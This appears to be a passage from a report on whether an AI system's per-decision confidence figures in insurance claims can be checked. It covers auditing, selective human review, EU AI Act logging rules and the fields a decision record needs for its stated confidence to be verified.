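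Some reviewers also know how the case ended. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people rated a chatbot's answer and then learned whether it was correct. Their trust rose by about half a point after right answers and fell by 1.4 points after wrong ones, and the type of confidence indicator they had seen no longer made a difference. Knowing the outcome might therefore protect a reviewer from an inflated figure, but it can also mislead. If an ombudsman has overturned the refusal, the 90% looks like a blunder, even though one outcome cannot show that it was badly calibrated.

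Unlike all of these readers, an auditor who samples many records can count the errors. Suppose the auditor checks thirty decisions marked 90% against the policy. If the figure is calibrated, about three should be wrong, and the chance of finding seven or more is under 3%. If the system is right only 75% of the time, the auditor has about a 65% chance of finding at least seven. A sample of thirty may therefore expose the overconfidence, but the auditor could easily miss it. An auditor who reads the thirty records without counting errors is closer to the people in Li and colleagues' first experiment, most of whom noticed nothing.

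The insurer counts a decision as right if its auditors agree with it, so the count is reliable only if the confidence figure has not influenced them. If they saw "90%" first, some of their agreement could come from the figure, and the system's true accuracy on the 400 earlier decisions could be below the measured 75%. Auditors who are averse to AI could instead make the system look less accurate than it is. The insurer can avoid both problems by having auditors decide what the policy covers before they see the system's decision or its confidence.

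An insurer could also run the missing experiment on logged figures. It would take records from its audited claims, where it already knows the right answers, and randomly show reviewers a confidence figure of 90%, 75% or none. It would then compare how often each group caught wrong refusals and overturned right ones.

### Confident errors that nobody reviews

A confidence figure can mislead an organisation even if nobody misreads it, because it often determines which records people see. Suppose the insurer sends every claim with a stated confidence below 90% to a person and lets the system decide the rest. The results for an invented month with 1,000 claims might be as follows.

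| Stated confidence | Claims | Wrong decisions | Reviewed by a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% or higher | 800 | 200 | none |
| Below 90% | 200 | 80 | all |

If the reviewers catch every error they see, they correct 80 wrong decisions. The other 200, or 71% of the total, go out to customers. The insurer's statistics look reassuring because reviewers found many errors among the doubtful claims, as expected if the confidence figures work. But the insurer learns the outcomes of confident claims only when customers dispute them. If it trusts the 90% figure, it will expect at most 80 errors among those claims instead of 200.

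Selecting doubtful claims is still a better way to correct errors than selecting at random, since a random 200 claims would contain about 56 errors instead of 80. But the selected claims give no information about the rest, and the insurer can't use them to recalibrate the 90% figure because none of them was logged at 90%.

In Kaddour and colleagues' software tests, the models gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success in the ordinary review. A rule that sent a person only the patches with lower estimates would have missed most of the failures. Agreement rates can also be high for a wrong answer if every run makes the same misreading.

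Review also helps only if reviewers are better than the system on the cases they receive. The people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were no better than the model, even when it was unsure. This is a reason for an insurer to send doubtful claims to senior handlers, along with the complete file.

To find high-confidence errors, the insurer has to review a random sample of high-confidence claims. It should hide the confidence figure from the reviewers, since people in the same experiment followed the model more readily when its confidence was above 80%. Suppose reviewers check 50 of the 800 high-confidence claims and find 12 wrong. The estimated error rate is 24%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 37%. In this example, reviewing 50 extra files a month would be enough to show that the true error rate is above the 10% implied by the confidence figure.

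## What must a record contain for its figure to be checked?

An insurer that reviews 50 confident claims and finds 12 wrong learns something about its 90% figures only if all of those figures came from the same model, prompt and kind of measurement. A log entry that reads "confidence: 90%" contains none of these details. European law requires neither these details nor the figure itself.

### What the EU AI Act requires

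The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on *high-risk* systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. *Article 12* of the Act requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The list does not include a score for how close the match was.

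The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions that come with a system to state its expected level of accuracy, the metric used and any known circumstances that could change that accuracy. Where applicable, the provider must also explain how to interpret the system's output and logs, so a buyer could reasonably ask what a confidence field means. The European Commission's *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy. But these declarations describe the whole system, and a system that is right 85% of the time overall could still be right only 75% of the time when it states 90% confidence.

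The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that EU financial law already requires. Six months may be too short for checking a confidence figure, since complaints can arrive later and auditors need the original file to decide whether the system was right.

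None of the four articles mentions a confidence figure for individual decisions. They also don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

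The system that decided claim 4127 is probably not high-risk. The Act's entry on insurance, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. *Essential Services*, a European Commission page of examples, excludes claims management from that entry even for health insurance, because checking whether a claim is valid under the policy is not pricing a risk. However, a system that recommends whether someone should receive unemployment benefits is high-risk, even if an official makes the final decision.

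### Standards, insurance supervision and audit trails

Technical standards could be more specific than the Act, but they are late, and the European Union gives this delay as one reason for the postponement. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging. An insurer would have to check the final text for any rule about confidence.

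EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, issued its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) to make national supervisors apply existing law consistently. In its announcement of the Opinion, EIOPA (2025) lists record-keeping, explainability and human oversight among the framework's subjects but doesn't ask for a confidence figure on each decision.

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail in which every entry identifies the system, the person or program that acted, the model, the dataset and the deployment. Each entry also contains a *hash*, a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If somebody changed a recorded confidence from 0.90 to 0.60 after a complaint, the hashes would no longer match. A person who could rewrite all the later entries might still hide the change, so the design allows for digital signatures and outside timestamps.

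The hashes protect an overconfident 0.90 as well as an accurate one. The core fields don't include confidence, though an industry could add required fields of its own. Ojewale and colleagues also want the trail to include test results and what the tests covered, so later reviewers know what the organisation had checked before release. Those results apply to a version of the model, and the proposal doesn't connect them to the confidence figure on a particular decision.

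The 2026 Singapore Consensus, led by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), makes auditability one of ten principles for managing AI agents. According to its executive summary, the practices behind these principles vary considerably in maturity. A separate note on research priorities in the same report calls for benchmarks that close the gap between reliability in tests and in real use. Such benchmarks would also help with confidence figures, but the executive summary doesn't explain how to validate such figures.

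### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

In *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015), the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence tells intelligence analysts to separate how likely an event is from how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Likelihood has a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence depends on the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

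The label "Confidence: 90%" can confuse how likely a decision is to be right with how certain that estimate is. Suppose one insurer audited 400 decisions and found 300 right, while another audited 4 and found 3 right. Both would estimate a 75% likelihood that a decision is right, but the 95% interval would be 71% to 79% for the first insurer and 30% to 95% for the second. On the intelligence scale, the first interval fits within "likely", while the second runs from "unlikely" to "very likely".

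A count and an interval therefore convey part of what an analyst's confidence level conveys, and an outsider can recalculate them. But the interval accounts only for chance in the auditors' selection of cases, and it would be just as narrow if they had misread the policy in all 400.

Under the directive, analysts should also identify, where appropriate, developments that would change their uncertainty. A decision record can similarly list the conditions under which its figure no longer applies. But careful wording doesn't make an estimate accurate. To learn whether events called "very likely" happen 80% to 95% of the time, someone has to count how many of them happened.

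### The fields and the errors they expose

The record first has to name the event that the figure refers to, so that a reader knows which count to check it against. Suppose customers got only 20 of the insurer's 400 audited decisions overturned. Counting every other decision as right would give an accuracy of 95%, above the stated 90%. But the insurer's auditors agreed with only 75% of the decisions.

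A record must include the source of its confidence figure and the exact prompt, so that readers can tell whether two figures are comparable. If a software update started filling the confidence field with the answer's token probability, the entry for claim 4127 would rise from 0.90 to 0.97 even though the model had not changed. The stored prompt would also show whether a new instruction told the model to sound sure, and whether the model gave its confidence before or after deciding.

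The record must keep the raw value even when the insurer corrects it. A temperature of 2 turns 0.90 into 0.75, because it replaces odds of 9 to 1 with their square root, 3 to 1. If the software applied the correction twice by mistake, the odds would fall to about 1.73 to 1 and the record would show 0.63. A reviewer who saw only the 0.63 couldn't find the error or undo it. The record should also distinguish a figure that the model gave from a default that the logging software inserted.

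A reviewer needs the model version to find the right audit, since a new version can be much better or worse calibrated. The reviewer also needs the date, because a provider may change a model without changing its name.

The record must also identify the group of past cases that the figure is compared with. For claim 4127, these are the 400 audited decisions in which the system stated 90%. The insurer should record how and when it chose the group. Otherwise, an employee answering a complaint could try several groups and quote the one with the best result. A link to the list of cases would let an outside auditor reread some of them, as long as the original files remain available. A hash isn't enough, because an auditor can use it to confirm that a file is unchanged but can't read the policy from it.

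A record should give the number of cases, the observed accuracy and its interval so that readers can spot results that could be due to luck, such as 3 right out of 4. It should also state when the measurement expires, so that an old figure isn't attached to new decisions. The measurement should expire when the model, prompt, settings or policy wording changes, and on a set date for retesting even if nothing seems to have changed. Software can enforce some of these conditions, for instance by removing the observed accuracy from new records as soon as the model's identifier changes.

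### The full record for claim 4127

The insurer's existing entry would fill only one line of such a record.

| Field | Bare entry | Full record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | – | "Not covered" |
| Event | – | The insurer's auditors, after reviewing the complete file, agree that the policy does not cover the loss |
| Source | – | Stated confidence |
| Prompt | – | Full text and version number, including when the model had to give the figure |
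| Raw value | 90% | 0.90, given by the model |
| Model | – | Version, settings, and date and time of the decision |
| Past cases | – | 400 audited decisions in which the system stated 90%, with a link to the list, how the insurer chose them and when |
| Observed accuracy | – | 300 of 400 right, or 75% (95% interval 71% to 79%) |
| Did the auditors see the figure first? | – | Unknown |
| Other measurements | – | Probability of 0.97 for the answer token, given the written reasoning; 8 of 10 fresh runs refused the claim (95% interval 49% to 94%); conformal set at a 90% coverage target contains both "covered" and "not covered" |
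| Expires | – | When the model, prompt, settings or policy wording changes, or at the next scheduled test |

A reader can now see that 0.90 lies outside the interval for decisions of its kind. The bare entry gives no hint of this.

The record lists the other measurements on a separate line because they refer to different events. Averaging the stated confidence, the token probability and the agreement rate would give 0.89, which seems to support the 90% but isn't the probability of any event.

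The full record is longer, but little of it is specific to the claim, so the insurer can store the audit once and link every decision in the group to it. This would fit the dataset identifiers that Ojewale and colleagues propose. Their trail only allows additions, so the insurer would add an auditor's later verdict on claim 4127 as a new entry and leave the original figure unchanged.

### Refusals that nobody disputes

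The insurer rarely learns whether a refusal was right, and disputes are a poor substitute for audits. Suppose the system refuses 1,000 claims in a year and 250 of the refusals are wrong. Customers dispute 50 of the wrong refusals and 30 of the right ones, and only the disputes over wrong refusals succeed, all 50 of them. Successful disputes then make up 5% of all refusals and 62.5% of disputed refusals, while the true error rate is 25%.

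Insurers can check their refusals more easily than banks can. A bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, but an insurer's auditors can still read the policy and the file after the insurer refuses a claim. Their audits need to include refusals that nobody disputed.

They don't have to read them all. The insurer could audit all 80 disputed refusals and a random tenth of the other 920. Those 92 files would contain about 20 wrong refusals, each standing for ten, which gives the right total:

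$$50 + 10 \times 20 = 250$$

The calculation works only if the insurer records each file's chance of selection, here 100% or 10%. Adding the two groups without weights would give 70 errors in 172 files, or 41%.

Auditors will be unable to judge some decisions, for example because nobody photographed the damage before the repairs. Suppose the insurer originally drew 440 decisions, and its auditors could judge only 400 of them and found 300 correct. The system's accuracy on the full sample would be 68% (300/440) if the other 40 were all wrong and 77% (340/440) if they were all right. The record should therefore include the number of unjudged decisions, since they may well be harder than the rest.

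### Auditors who have seen the figure

The "unknown" in the record for claim 4127 matters because a stated confidence can influence the people who check the decision. Suppose that seeing "90%" leads auditors to overlook one wrong decision in five. If they found 100 errors, there would actually be 125, and the system's true accuracy would be 69%, not 75%.

The mistake could also grow. If the insurer used these labels to correct its figures, the corrected figures would still be too high, and auditors who saw them would again agree too often. The European Commission's text of Article 15 requires safeguards against a similar feedback loop, but only in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. The insurer's model doesn't learn from the audits, although the correction would use their labels.

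The best remedy is blind review, in which auditors decide each claim before they see the system's decision. The insurer also has to remove the refusal letter from the file, since it reveals the decision. To find out how much seeing the decisions biased the old labels, the insurer could have other auditors review a random sample of the 400 decisions blind and compare the results.

Blind review can't remove mistakes that the auditors and the model share. If they all read an ambiguous exclusion in the insurer's favour, the figure can look calibrated even though courts would side with the customers. Giving some files to two auditors who work separately would show how often they disagree, and an outside lawyer could check a few of the cases on which they agree.

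Ordinary logs may not show whether a review was blind. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. It proposes a minimum record of the interaction itself. For confidence figures, the most useful addition would be a record of what each reviewer saw before giving a verdict, and when they saw it.

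### Decisions with few precedents

Some decisions have hardly any past cases to compare with. Suppose the insurer introduces a new clause on flood barriers, and auditors have upheld all five decisions made under it. The 95% interval for the rate at which auditors uphold such decisions runs from 57% to 100%, so the perfect score is weak evidence of a high rate.

The insurer could use a broader group instead, such as all decisions marked 90%, but it would be assuming that decisions under the new clause are about as difficult as the others. It could also combine the two. If it treats the broader group's 75% as worth 20 cases, the estimate for the new clause is

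$$\frac{0.75 \times 20 + 5}{20 + 5} = 0.80.$$

The weight of 20 is a judgment about how similar the cases are. With a weight of 100, the estimate would be 76%, so the record has to show the weight as well as the result. If nobody has audited any decisions under the clause, any percentage comes entirely from other kinds of claims, and the record should make that plain or leave the observed accuracy blank.

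### The cost of labels

Audits take up the time of people who are qualified to overrule the system. The number needed for a 95% interval that extends a distance $h$ on either side of the estimate is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy. At 75% accuracy, an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points takes about 72 audits, or 36 hours if each file takes half an hour. Plus or minus 5 points takes 288 audits and 144 hours. Halving the width of the interval always quadruples the work.

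The smallest of these audits would probably show that the 90% is too high, because an interval from 65% to 85% excludes it. A random sample of 72 works about as well for 10,000 decisions as for 1,000, as long as they come from the same system and involve the same kinds of claims. The insurer needs more audits if it wants separate results for each kind of claim, such as storm or theft.

An insurer can set audit priorities by asking whom a wrong figure would harm. AAE (2025), a note by Europe's actuarial association on EIOPA's Opinion, supports matching effort to the insurer's size and complexity and to the possible effect on policyholders. By that reasoning, large refused claims deserve more audits than small approved ones, provided the insurer records how likely each kind of claim was to be selected and weights the results accordingly.

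If even 72 audits cost too much, the insurer can leave the confidence field out of its records.
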